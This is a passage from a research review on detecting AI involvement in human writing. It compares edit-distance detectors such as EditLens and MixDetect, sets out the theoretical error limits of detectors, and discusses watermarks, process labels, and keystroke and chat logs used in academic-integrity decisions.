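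For embedding distance, the two limits are 0.03 and 0.15, so a distance of 0.09 becomes a score of 0.5. Thai and colleagues set the lower limit partly by inspecting edits and deciding which ones, such as an added comma or a corrected typo, were small enough to leave the text entirely human. They set the upper limit where it best separated the heaviest edits from fully generated text. They then trained a language model to predict the score from the edited version alone.

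To check the distances against human judgment, three people who were used to reading AI text looked at two edited versions of each of 100 drafts and chose the one they thought the AI had edited more. With the embedding distance counted as a fourth judge, agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The measure broadly matches human judgment, but many cases are disputed.

On the team's test set, EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with a macro-F1 (the average of the three classes' F1 scores) of 0.904, compared with 0.727 for GPTZero and 0.695 for the then-current version of Pangram. Its score also correlated more strongly with edit distance on APT-Eval than Pangram's did (0.80 compared with 0.62). The team also applied nine stock edits from the writing assistant Grammarly. "Fix any mistakes" got the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make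 it more detailed" got the highest.

Independent tests of EditLens have given less favorable results. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller public version on 16 sets of human and machine text, many of them containing short posts or text altered to evade detection. Its AUROC ranged from 0.31 to 0.75. Shan and colleagues tested the same public version on cleaner text and got 0.97. An EditLens score probably means little for text unlike the data EditLens was trained on.

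### Scope times intensity

A single distance hides where the editing happened. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, therefore split it into scope $Q$, the share of words that the model affected, and intensity $M$, the average size of the change to those words. The overall magnitude is their product:

$$S = Q \times M$$

If a model lightly adjusts 60 words of a 100-word paragraph, with an intensity of 0.2, then $S$ is 0.12. $S$ is also 0.12 if the model rewrites 15 words with an intensity of 0.8. The first edit might only proofread the paragraph while the second gives it a new conclusion, and only $Q$ and $M$ distinguish the two.

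Bao and colleagues trained a small language model to predict, for each word of a finished text, whether AI editing had affected it and how strongly. To build the training labels, they aligned each draft in EditLens's data with its edited version. A word kept from the draft gets 0. A word that replaced another gets 1 minus the similarity of the two in context, so a near-synonym scores low. A word with no counterpart in the draft gets 1. The Edit-Only version of the model was trained on human and AI-edited texts, and the Full version was also trained on fully generated texts, in which every word counted as a maximal edit.

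MixDetect's Full version reached a macro-F1 of 0.916 on the three classes, and its Edit-Only version 0.848. Bao and colleagues compare the 0.916 with 0.881 for the smaller public EditLens. Thai and colleagues had reported 0.904 for their best EditLens model, so the advance in classification is slight, although MixDetect is far smaller than that model. On emails, which neither team trained on, MixDetect scored 0.865 and the large EditLens 0.866. MixDetect's main addition is locating the edits, which it does with an AUROC of 0.885 across words. Separating scope from intensity lowers this figure, since a variant that predicted one combined score per word reached 0.945.

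Bao and colleagues also checked whether $S$ moves in the right direction. Its average stayed at 0.011 when people revised their own essays but was 0.594 for AI-edited versions of the same essays, so the score responds to machine editing and not to revision in general.

People's edits to AI text usually lower the score. With Edit-Only, $S$ fell by 0.192 on average after professional writers reworked AI passages, and it fell for 97% of the passages. On a second collection, of chatbot answers edited by experts, it fell by only 0.070 and for about two thirds of the texts. With Full, it fell for 78% of the professional writers' passages and 70% of the chatbot answers. In the professionals' passages, word scores dropped by 0.309 inside the edited regions and by 0.106 outside them. The model scores each word in context, so changing a sentence also changes the estimate for its neighbors.

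When a model edited text that was already AI-generated, $S$ rose by between 0.03 and 0.16. Bao and colleagues regard this as correct because more AI editing took place. But the AI share of the text could not rise, because a machine had written every word to begin with. In a similar test, EditLens's average score fell by 0.05. $S$ seems to mix a measure of accumulated editing with a measure of how much of the text is AI's.

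### Is there one scale from human to machine?

All these scores assume that editing moves a text along a line that ends at fully generated writing. Quaremba and colleagues offer the best evidence for such a line. They fed human and machine texts to Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on its internal activations. A text's score is its position along the direction that best separates the two groups. Although the training labels only distinguished human from machine, the score rose with the strength of AI editing on samples from APT-Eval and the EditLens data. The relationship was strong when they averaged separate probes for each layer and moderate when they trained one probe on all layers together. They did not test the probe as a detector of degrees of editing, and a trend across hundreds of texts is weak evidence of how accurately it would place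 one essay.

Shan and colleagues' results fit this picture less well. They compared about 45,000 human and generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones on 14 simple features of style. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it used words more evenly. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered the entropy. It mainly reduced the proportion of content words, a feature that barely helps to identify generated text. A classifier using the 14 features separated edited from generated text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but edited from human text with an AUROC of only 0.80. Three open models did all the editing, and one of them raised entropy, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

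The two findings are compatible. A probe trained to separate human from machine text can measure change only along that one direction, while editing also changes a text in other ways. A score of 0.5 can therefore reasonably mean that a text was edited more than one scoring 0.3, but it does not mean that the text is half AI.

### From a score to a decision

Computing any of these distances requires the person's draft, and a teacher or editor usually has only the final text. EditLens and MixDetect need the draft for training but not for use. That works, but the result is an estimate of the distance, not a measurement. Thai and colleagues show that the best possible prediction is the average change over all the drafts that could have led to the text. If a passage is equally likely to be untouched human writing, which scores 0, or the product of an edit scoring 0.8, the best prediction is 0.4,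 which is wrong in both cases. Anyone who has the draft can compute the distance directly, without a detector.

The measures can also miss what matters most in an edit. EditLens's lower limit handles a stray comma, and MixDetect gives a small weight to near-synonyms, but neither helps when a model replaces "because" with "although". In a 500-word essay, one replaced word can add at most 1/500, or 0.002, to the reference value of $S$, whether or not it reverses the argument. Deletions are a bigger problem, because soft n-grams scores a text as unchanged if the model only cut things from it, and MixDetect's labels cannot mark missing words. A model could therefore remove every caveat from an essay without affecting either measure.

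A partial remedy is to judge ideas separately from prose, as Desai and colleagues had their models do. When a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, the best models attributed the ideas to the person 96–99% of the time. These models' scores ranged from 30% to 98% when a person had written up an AI's ideas.

Like the AI share, even a perfectly accurate score would need a cut-off before a university could act on it. With EditLens, the best cut-off was about 0.04 for separating human text from text with any AI involvement, and at least 0.96 for isolating fully generated text. Supporters can fairly count this as a strength, because each university could set its own limit instead of accepting the detector makers' choice.

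Strict limits, however, lead to more false accusations. When Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, counting "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. A rule that allows some AI editing but forbids more is also difficult to enforce. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after testing detectors including Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero.

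## Whether the text resembles machine writing

EditLens and MixDetect infer from a finished text what a model did to it. Like any detector that has only the text, they respond to how closely the words match the statistical patterns of known machine or human writing. This resemblance usually indicates the text's origin, which is why detectors work, but a text can resemble one kind of writing and come from the other. Philosophers of art were arguing about the clearest example of this mismatch long before chatbots existed.

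### Same words, different histories

In Jorge Luis Borges's story *Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote*, a French writer of the early twentieth century sets out to write parts of *Don Quixote* word for word without copying them. If he succeeds, his text will be identical to Cervantes's but have a different history.

Whether Menard has written anything new depends on what makes a work the work it is, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this varied between the arts. In the arts he called autographic, such as painting, a work's identity depends on its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* gives the example of Raphael's *Madonna del Granduca*. Only the canvas Raphael painted in 1505 is that work, and even an indistinguishable copy is not. In allographic arts, such as literature and music, history doesn't matter in this way. A book is a copy of *Ulysses*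 if it matches the original letter for letter, whoever printed it.

By Goodman's test, Menard has only produced another copy of Cervantes's book. Terrone (2018), in *Appearance and History*, reviews objections from several philosophers who think history matters in every art, so Menard's book would be a different work. Terrone replies with a distinction from David Davies. An object can count as an instance of a work because it has the right appearance or the right history. Menard's book has the appearance of Cervantes's, so a reader could use it to read Cervantes, but its history leads back to Menard.

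AI detection needs the same distinction. A teacher who accuses a student of using a chatbot is making a claim about history, while a detector checks appearance. An art expert is better placed, because a painting's appearance carries some of its history with it, in details too small for a forger to be sure of matching. A typed text has no such details beyond its spelling. The argument against reading origin off the words has three premises and a conclusion:

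1. Whether a machine produced a text is a fact about its past.
2. A person and a machine can produce the same words.
3. A detector that reads only the words treats identical texts identically.
4. So when a person and a machine have produced the same text, the detector must be wrong about one of them.

Two people, or a person and a model, can easily write the same one-line email independently, but they will almost never write the same 500-word essay that way. Editing makes long matches much more likely, because a model asked to correct a clean draft may return it unchanged, as probably happened with some of the texts in MixSet.

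### The lowest error any detector can reach

Most long texts have no exact duplicate, so the practical limit depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Suppose that people and a chatbot always answer an invitation with one of three replies.

| Reply | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks, that works. | 50% | 20% |
| Yes, that suits me. | 30% | 30% |
| Great, see you then! | 20% | 50% |

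A detector that flags only "Great, see you then!" mistakes 20% of the people for the chatbot and misses 50% of the chatbot's replies. If it also flags "Yes, that suits me", it mistakes 50% of the people for the chatbot and misses 20% of the chatbot's replies. The two error rates add up to 70% in both cases, and no other choice of replies to flag gives a lower total.

The sum depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. TV is 0 if people and machines write the same things equally often, and 1 if they never write the same thing. In the example it is 0.3.

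The general result takes one line to derive. Call the set of texts that a detector flags $F$. The share of human texts in that set, $h(F)$, is the false positive rate. The share of machine texts in it, $m(F)$, is the recall, so the miss rate is $1 - m(F)$. Adding the two errors gives

$$h(F) + 1 - m(F) = 1 - \big(m(F) - h(F)\big) \ge 1 - \text{TV}$$

The inequality holds because $m(F) - h(F)$ is the gap for one set, and TV is the largest gap for any set. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, also point out that a detector can reach this limit exactly by flagging every text that the machine is at least as likely to write as a person is.

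Suppose TV is 0.9. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts must then miss at least 9% of machine texts. If TV is 0.2, a detector with the same false positive rate must miss at least 79%. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a matching limit on AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

This allows an AUROC of up to 0.995 when TV is 0.9, but only 0.68 when it is 0.2.

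Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models learned to write more like people. For ordinary output, this has not happened so far. The formula also gives a minimum for the distance, which must be at least a detector's recall minus its false positive rate. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Pangram had 97% recall and no false positives on the trusted English documents, so the distance between those two collections was around 0.97 or more.

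Sadasivan and colleagues stress that the limit applies to any two kinds of text, including a person's writing and the output of a model trained to imitate that person. This matters for mixed work because the label rule decides which two kinds of text the detector has to separate. If "AI" means any text that a model has written or edited, the AI class includes drafts in which a model corrected two words, and these overlap almost completely with human writing. Under that rule, no detector that reads only the text can do well on lightly corrected drafts.

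Chakraborty and colleagues show that the limit loosens when a detector can examine several texts from one source, such as a social media account that might be a bot. With five independent replies to invitations, the distance in the example above rises from 0.30 to 0.59, and with ten it reaches 0.76. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance for a single text, so halving the distance quadruples the number of texts. The calculation assumes that every text came from the same source, which suits a bot account better than a student who used a chatbot for two essays out of ten.

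### Evidence from outside the ordinary wording

Watermarks and signed metadata avoid this limit because they add evidence. In the watermarking method that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, each word determines a pseudo-random division of the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model then favors green words. Someone who knows the procedure can count the green words in a passage. If the two lists are equally long, an ordinary 200-word passage should contain about 100, give or take 7, so one with 150 is almost certainly watermarked. The watermark raises TV by making the machine's texts differ from human ones in a way that readers don't notice. In one test on news articles, this method detected 99.8% of AI texts with a false positive rate of 1%.

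A detected watermark points to the system that generated the words, but doesn't show whether it wrote from scratch or polished someone's draft. A missing watermark shows even less, since many models don't use one and paraphrasing can remove it. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran watermarked passages of about 300 tokens through a paraphrasing model several times, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%, although every word was still machine-made. They also showed that an attacker can query a watermarked model many times, learn the watermark's pattern and write text by hand that the test attributes to the model.

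Signed metadata can distinguish identical texts more directly, because two files with the same words can carry different records. But a record of which software made or processed a file cannot show how much of the thinking a person did.

### Making resemblance the definition

Another response is to give up on origin and make resemblance the thing to detect. This fits how detectors work. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, write the best possible test for a text $x$ as a ratio:

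$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_{\mathcal{M}}(x)}{P_{\mathcal{Q}}(x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model would produce $x$, and the denominator is the probability that human writers would. Nobody knows the denominator, so detectors approximate it. Binoculars, for example, uses a second language model for comparison. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and measures how much less probable the altered versions are under the model.

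Koike and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the same ratio is also the best test of whether the model saw $x$ during training. In their experiments, methods that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, and Binoculars was the best method at both. A high score can therefore mean that a model is likely to generate the text or that it was trained on it. A person's essay may look more machine-written if it was in the training data. The experiments covered only methods based on word probabilities, so trained classifiers such as Pangram may not behave the same way.

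The paraphrasing experiment by Tripto and colleagues shows why resemblance to machine writing is an appealing target for AI detection. When ChatGPT or Google's PaLM 2 paraphrased a text, their best classifier mostly attributed the result to that model. When the paraphrasing tool had no strong style of its own, the classifier's mistakes were more scattered. A classifier that attributes a paraphrased human text to ChatGPT has correctly identified the text's current style, even though a person wrote the original.

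Dycke and colleagues define resemblance with an exact rule. Given a length $n$ and a reference corpus of human writing, the rule checks whether each run of $n$ consecutive words (an n-gram) in a text appears in the corpus. Any stretch whose n-grams all appear there counts as human, and the rest of the text counts as AI.

Suppose $n = 2$ and the corpus has two lines, "the council cut the budget" and "night buses run late". The sentence "the council cut the night buses" is human by this rule. The pair "the night" is not in the corpus, but "the council cut the" and "night buses" cover every word. If the writer chooses "axed" instead of "cut", the words "axed the" become AI, because no pair in the sentence that includes "axed" or the second "the" appears in the corpus. These labels are the same whether a person or a model wrote the sentence.

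This avoids the problem of identical texts, because the label depends only on the words and the corpus. Anyone who has both can apply the rule without error, so the limit based on total variation no longer applies. The drawback is that "AI" comes to mean "absent from this corpus", so a chatbot's cliché is labeled human and a person's unusual phrase is labeled AI. Adding texts to the corpus can only change labels from AI to human, so with a large enough corpus nearly everything would count as human. The labels also depend on $n$. When Dycke and colleagues applied the rule to AITDNA, their logged co-writing dataset, they used its purely human texts as the corpus and settled on pairs of words, because single words matched too easily and runs of three too rarely.

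They also propose a version that uses only the writer's own past work as the corpus, which is closer to how a teacher notices that an essay doesn't sound like the student. They couldn't test it, because most AITDNA participants had written only one text without AI. A text of 450 words contains at most 449 different word pairs, and an essay on another topic will share few of them. They tried several values of $n$ and found none that made sense. Even with many old essays, the rule would count a new subject or a better vocabulary as AI, and it would count a chatbot's prose as the student's own if the student had used the chatbot for the old essays too.

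### What human editors did to the scores

Resemblance can also change when no machine is involved. *Style as a Confound* compares 135,389 documents that a company edited for non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2025 with the versions its native-speaking editors sent back. About half were academic papers, and more than a third were admissions documents. The company allowed AI tools only for catching mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation, and prohibited AI rewriting. The median edit deleted and added text amounting to 17.5% of the original's length.

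The study ran both versions through 13 publicly available detectors of three kinds. Some measure how predictable the words are, some compare probabilities in more elaborate ways without training on labeled examples, and some are trained classifiers. These results cover seven of the detectors on the 104,752 pairs from 2018–2022, which the study treats as human throughout.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
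|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Word predictability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability comparison | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+ | Probability comparison | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | Probability comparison | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |

The same human edits shifted scores from Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ toward AI writing and scores from RADAR and MAGE toward human writing. More editing generally moved each detector's scores further in the same direction. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 for the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes, and by the study's own standard the shifts were large enough to matter in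 only 7 of the 13 detectors.

The very high flag rates need careful interpretation because the study converted each detector's output to a common scale and flagged everything above 0.5, without adjusting the cutoff to each detector. A flag rate near 100% on human documents reflects that cutoff more than how well the detector ranks texts. The study argues that its before-and-after comparisons don't depend on the cutoff. This is true of the changes in scores but not of the changes in flag rates, since a detector that already flags everything cannot flag more. The study also reports two sets of flag rates for 2018–2022 that differ by up to about 16 percentage points. They agree on the direction of every sizable change except for the detector DiVeye, whose flag rate rises slightly in one set and falls in the other.

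The study also did not include AI-written documents, so it cannot show whether professional editing changes the scores of such documents in the same way. It did not test Pangram or GPTZero. One of its authors works for the editing company. The effects shrank after ChatGPT's release, with MAGE's average drop going from 0.13 to 0.03. The study suggests that ordinary writing has become more like professionally edited writing, but some of the later "originals" may have passed through a chatbot before they reached the editors.

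The basic finding doesn't depend on these details. A human editor improved a human document, and several detectors' scores changed, some rising and some falling. Each detector measures resemblance to machine writing differently, so "resembles AI" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the reference texts and the measure.

### Whether resemblance can stand in for origin

Resemblance to machine writing is a very good stand-in for AI involvement in texts like A, which a person wrote alone, and E, which a chatbot wrote alone. The best detectors make few mistakes on such texts, and a person is unlikely to write like a chatbot throughout a long document by accident. Resemblance is a much worse stand-in for mixed work. Heavy polishing can make B, which a person drafted, look like C, where the chatbot wrote all the prose, or even like E. A thorough rewrite can make D look human although its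 argument came from the chatbot.

Even if the false positive rate is 0.1% across all writers, one person might be flagged for almost everything they write because their natural style is close to a model's. Collecting more samples from that person makes the problem worse. Suppose an employee always answers invitations with "Great, see you then!" The chatbot in the earlier example uses that reply 2.5 times as often as people do, so ten of them appear to favor the chatbot by more than 9,500 to 1. The calculation is wrong because it compares the employee with people in general and treats one person's habit as ten independent pieces of evidence. Replies from before the employee had access to a chatbot would show whether they already wrote this way, which is the best argument for comparing writers with their own past writing.

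How closely human writing resembles machine writing also changes over time. Geng and Poibeau cite studies that find traces of chatbot vocabulary even in people's speech, and they expect the gap between human and machine writing to narrow, though not close, as people pick up more of the machines' habits. A text by someone who learned to write partly by reading chatbots may then look machine-written when compared with a corpus from 2019 but human-written when compared with one from 2030, even though its history is the same.

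Whether resemblance is enough to act on depends on the decision. A magazine can reasonably reject stories because they read like a chatbot's, as long as it gives that as the reason. But a university that punishes a student for using AI is making a claim about what the student did, and for mixed work the wording alone is weak evidence of that.

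## Who did what, and in what order

Another approach is to use process labels, which classify a text by who drafted it, who revised it, and what the person asked the machine to do, rather than by its final wording. Texts C and D are the strongest examples in favor of such labels, because in both the final wording doesn't show whose argument it is.

### Six sequences of steps

PAN, a workshop series on digital text forensics, used process labels in a contest. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* that 22 teams tried to sort 140,756 texts into six classes. Most of the texts came from existing datasets, and the organizers labeled each one by how it was produced.

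| Class | How such texts came about | Training texts | Winner's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human-written | People wrote essays, news, peer reviews and other texts | 75,270 | 62.7% |
| Human-written, then machine-polished | A model polished a person's text | 95,398 | 85.2% |
| Machine-written, then machine-humanized | A model wrote a text, and a model then disguised it as human writing | 91,232 | 68.2% |
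| Human-initiated, then machine-continued | A model carried on from a person's opening | 10,740 | 73.5% |
| Deeply mixed | Human and machine passages alternate | 14,910 | 94.8% |
| Machine-written, then human-edited | People reworked a model's text | 1,368 | 2.4% |

The winning system, by Macko, averaged 64.5% recall across the six classes, compared with 48.3% for the organizers' baseline. Macko also won PAN's other contest that year, on telling human text from purely machine-written text, with an average score of 0.99. Recognizing machine-written text was evidently much easier than identifying the step at which a machine was used.

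No team scored above 9.8% on the last class, which is text D's. Macko's system identified 61 of the class's 2,557 test texts. It labeled 1,002 as "human-written, then machine-polished", which has the same two contributors in the reverse order, and another 425 as purely human.

Some of that failure comes from the data. Human-edited machine texts made up less than half a percent of the training set. Most of them were creative paragraphs that professional writers had reworked, while most of the test texts were chatbot answers that experts had corrected. Such texts are scarce because people have to edit them, whereas a model can polish human texts for almost no money. *Triospect* (2026), a paper on detecting disguised AI text, puts the cost of having five annotators edit 250 machine texts at about $2,000.

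The 94.8% score overstates how well the system handles deeply mixed text. All 12,500 test texts in that class came from one collection, whose makers joined human and machine sentences in two or three blocks. These texts were far less mixed than those in AITDNA, a dataset of logged co-writing, where a text switches between person and model about 23 times.

The system also misclassified 11,531 of the 34,509 fully human texts, a third of them, as machine-polished. The leading commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes on human text, but they don't reconstruct the order of steps.

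The classes also don't cover every text. The organizers removed purely machine-written texts from this contest, so text E has no class. Neither does C, since the person wrote an outline and no prose for the model to polish or continue. No class includes the person's review before publication, which separates C from E. For one small collection, the organizers had GPT-4o polish people's own drafts, and the writers then edited the results. Elena Vicario followed the same steps with the article that Pangram scored as 96% AI. No class covers all three steps, and the organizers list the collection only under the human, machine-polished and human-edited classes. The final versions therefore presumably count as "machine-written, then human-edited", although a person wrote the first draft.

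Later work has not filled these gaps. The four-class scheme in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* varies only the prompt, so no person edits the output afterwards. PAN's six-class contest attracted many entries, but PAN dropped it for 2026, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026).

### How much of the order survives in the words

The style features that Shan and colleagues measured distinguish edited text from generated text, so B and C can often be told apart. But a classifier that sorted texts into human, edited and generated misclassified edited texts as human far more often than as generated.

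Text D is harder. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Baumler and colleagues with 81 participants, in which people's edits moved AI drafts toward their own style by about half a standard deviation. The edited drafts were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' own unaided writing. Whether the editing made the text theirs depends on whether one measures how far the edits moved it or which style it ended up closer to.

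Heavier editing can replace most of a model's wording while keeping its ideas. The annotators in *Triospect* replaced words, altered syntax and reordered the logic of paragraphs until they had changed more than half of the original content. They had to preserve the meaning, and a separate annotator checked a tenth of the texts to see whether they had. Under a 50% threshold, many of these texts could count as human, though by design every idea in them came from a model.

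### What the person asked for, and what the passage adds

Most rules about AI use concern purpose more than sequence. A lecturer may allow help with grammar and forbid help with the argument. Dycke and colleagues define two labels to capture this. An intent-based label depends on what the person asked the model to do, and a content-based label on what the resulting sentence contributes. Under either one, a sentence counts as AI only if its AI share reaches the threshold τ and it also breaks a rule. With university examinations in mind, they set τ at 50% and wrote these rules:

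- **Intent:** a machine-written sentence is allowed only if it came from a request to polish the language.
- **Content:** a machine-written sentence is forbidden if it directly answers the assignment question or contains a key idea or argument.

The intent rule and the content rule can disagree in either direction. Suppose the student writing about night buses asks a model to continue, and it adds "This decision has divided the town." The intent rule forbids the sentence because the student did not ask for polishing, but the content rule may allow it as filler. Suppose instead that the student asks the model to polish "The council acted too hastily" and it returns "The council should have consulted the night-shift workers who depend on these buses." The intent rule allows this, but the content rule forbids it because the model has supplied an argument.

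To apply the rules to AITDNA, Dycke and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, judge each sentence. To check its labels, two of the researchers labeled 70 randomly chosen AI sentences by hand. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.88 for intent and 0.80 for content. The model's labels matched theirs with F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.93. This is good agreement, and it makes sense that people agree more readily on what a request asked for than on what counts as a key idea. But the sample was small, and both annotators had helped design the study, so two lecturers from different departments might well agree less.

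An intent label can also be wrong if the recorded request doesn't match what the person wanted. In AITDNA's editor, a person who selected a passage and typed no instruction sent the model a default request to fix the grammar, so the log may record an intention the person never had.

Detectors score worst under these two labels because the request does not appear in the text. In an example from *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, a reviewer wrote, ungrammatically, that "The results is quite surprising" and called the analysis thorough. A model polished the review, keeping the reviewer's points and much of their order, and Pangram classified the polished version as AI. An intent rule that allows polishing would label the same version human.

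The five texts come out as follows, with τ at 50%.

| Text | Class in the PAN contest | Intent label | Content label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully human-written | Human | Human |
| B | Human-written, then machine-polished | Human | Human, unless the model replaced most words of a key sentence |
| C | None fits | AI | AI wherever a sentence carries a key claim |
| D | Machine-written, then human-edited | Human where the person reworded the sentence, AI elsewhere | Human where the person reworded the sentence, AI for any other key sentence |
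| E | None fits | AI | AI, except for filler |

The labels for C and D are backwards if the aim is to find out whose ideas they contain. The content rule applies to a sentence regardless of its source, so the claims in C count against the person who thought of them. In D, rewording a sentence takes its AI share below the threshold, so neither rule applies to it, whatever the model contributed. To label them better, a judge would need the outline behind C and the one-line request behind D.

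### Logs and replays

Several products now keep such records. Evisions' *Turnitin Attempts to Solve AI Cheating* describes Clarity, a writing space sold by Turnitin, which is best known for its plagiarism checker. Clarity captures a student's keystrokes, deletions, pauses, pastes and total time, and plays the session back to the instructor. Grammarly's Authorship records whether each word was typed, copied from an AI tool or taken from another source.

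Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested how much the timing of edits, without their content, reveals about AI assistance. They used CoAuthor's logged writing sessions and records of programmers working with an AI assistant. No public dataset records people pasting in a finished AI essay, so they simulated 400 sessions in which one to three pastes supplied 90–98% of the text and light edits followed at a real writer's pace.

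A classifier that used only features such as burst length and pauses identified the simulated pasting almost perfectly. It mistook one of more than 1,400 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming records for pasting. The largest burst of text had a median of 1,477 characters in the simulated sessions and at most 242 in the real ones. Davalos and Zhang concede that this difference is partly built in, because they defined the behavior that the classifier detected.

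Ordinary collaboration was much harder to detect. The classifier had an F1 of only 0.61 for sessions with little or no AI, which it confused with sessions in which people had accepted several suggestions. Those people kept about 93% of the characters that the AI inserted, so someone can build an essay largely out of short AI suggestions and leave a record that looks like normal writing. Davalos and Zhang regard the confusion as harmless because schools often permit such use, but it matters more to a school whose rule depends on what the student asked the model to do.

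Even for pasting, a low error rate can be misleading. A simpler rule that flags any burst longer than 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated sessions but also flagged 1.7% of the real ones. If 20 of 1,000 students pasted in their essays, the rule would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 17 others.

### Comparing the chat with the submission

A saved chat can show what the person asked for and what came back. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, measured how much of the chatbot's text ended up in people's work. Twenty-one participants wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work with a chatbot at hand, which gave 41 usable documents. For a submission $S$ and one chatbot message $A$, Tabach computes three scores:

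$$t = \frac{|T_3(S) \cap T_3(A)|}{|T_3(S)|} \qquad \ell = \frac{L(S,A)}{|S|} \qquad r = \frac{2M(S,A)}{|S|+|A|}$$

$T_3$ is the set of three-word sequences in a text, $L$ is the length in characters of the longest passage that appears in both texts, and $M$ is the total length of all matching passages. A submission's overlap score is the highest of the three values found when comparing it with each message in the chat separately.

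Suppose the chatbot wrote "Because ridership had fallen, the council cut the night buses" and the student submitted "The council cut the night buses because ridership had fallen". Leaving punctuation aside, six of the submission's eight three-word sequences appear in the chatbot's message, so $t$ is 0.75. The longest shared passage is 31 of 60 characters, so $\ell$ is 0.52. Tabach intends $r$ to catch rearranged text, but the standard Python routine for this matches passages only in their original order, so $r$ is also 0.52. The overlap score is 0.75.

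About half the writers had read a warning that an AI detector would scan their work. The median overlap was 0.953 for them and 0.978 for the others, and 35 of the 41 documents scored above 0.6. Most people had pasted a chatbot reply nearly word for word. The sample is small, the participants were mostly Tabach's own contacts, and a compulsory tutorial had just shown them how to use the chatbot, so the figures are weak evidence of how people write elsewhere.

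The score also leaves out most of the process. As Tabach points out, a writer who pastes the first reply and one who spends ten minutes refining it before pasting get the same score. Warned writers exchanged more messages with the chatbot than unwarned writers, an average of 3.0 per task against 2.4, but the difference barely showed in their overlap.

The formula has a worse problem with text B. If someone pastes their own draft into the chat, asks for corrections and submits the reply, the submission scores 1, just as E does, because it matches a chatbot message exactly and the formula uses only the chatbot's messages. Also comparing the submission with the person's messages, which the saved chat already contains, would separate the two cases. Stitching has the opposite effect. A submission that takes half its text from each of two long replies would score only about 0.5, though a machine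 wrote all of it.

### What the records miss

A log that only separates typing from pasting can't detect an answer retyped from a phone, but typing rhythm can still reveal the copying. Davalos and Zhang cite research by Crossley and colleagues that distinguished composed from transcribed essays with 99% accuracy, because transcribers type in long bursts with short pauses and few revisions. A student who knows this can slow down and add false starts, and Davalos and Zhang accept that retyping at a natural pace would defeat any method based only on timing.

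A second device also undermines saved chats, since a student can hand in an innocuous conversation and withhold the relevant one. No log can reveal a chatbot's role when someone takes an argument from it but composes every sentence alone, because the typing record would accurately show a person writing.

Records also go missing for innocent reasons. In Tabach's study, one document scored near zero because a software fault lost the chatbot's reply. Drafting in another program, dictating, working offline or pasting in a teacher's template can all produce the sudden jump that Davalos and Zhang's classifier treats as delegation. Their real sessions came from experiments in which people wrote inside the logging software, so the tiny error rate does not cover a student who drafts elsewhere and pastes in the result. They conclude that a flag can justify a conversation but not a finding of misconduct.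 Someone who wrote in a notebook may have no record at all, which is also a problem in copyright disputes, where some courts ask for records of how a work was made.

Every honest writer gives up some privacy to provide this evidence. A replay exposes abandoned sentences and long hesitations, and a saved chat may expose much more. Davalos and Zhang's method needs only the size and timing of changes, recorded as rarely as every 45 seconds, and not the words. But an intent label requires the writer's requests to the AI, which such a log doesn't include. To get labels that match its policy more closely, a school has to know more about how its students write.

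Davalos and Zhang would require anyone using such logs to tell students in plain language what the software records, show them the same timeline the instructor sees, and check the error rates for different groups beforehand, because people writing in a second language pause differently. Instructors would also need time to watch the replays; Evisions gives the example of a teacher with replays from 100 students.

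Logs are most trustworthy when nobody gains by faking them. Grammarly, which has a commercial interest in the example, describes a course taught by Dr. Harfe that used its Authorship reports. Students could keep, change or discard as much of an AI draft as they liked, provided the final essay represented their own perspective. They submitted the reports with their essays, and using more of the draft carried no penalty.

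## How much control the human had

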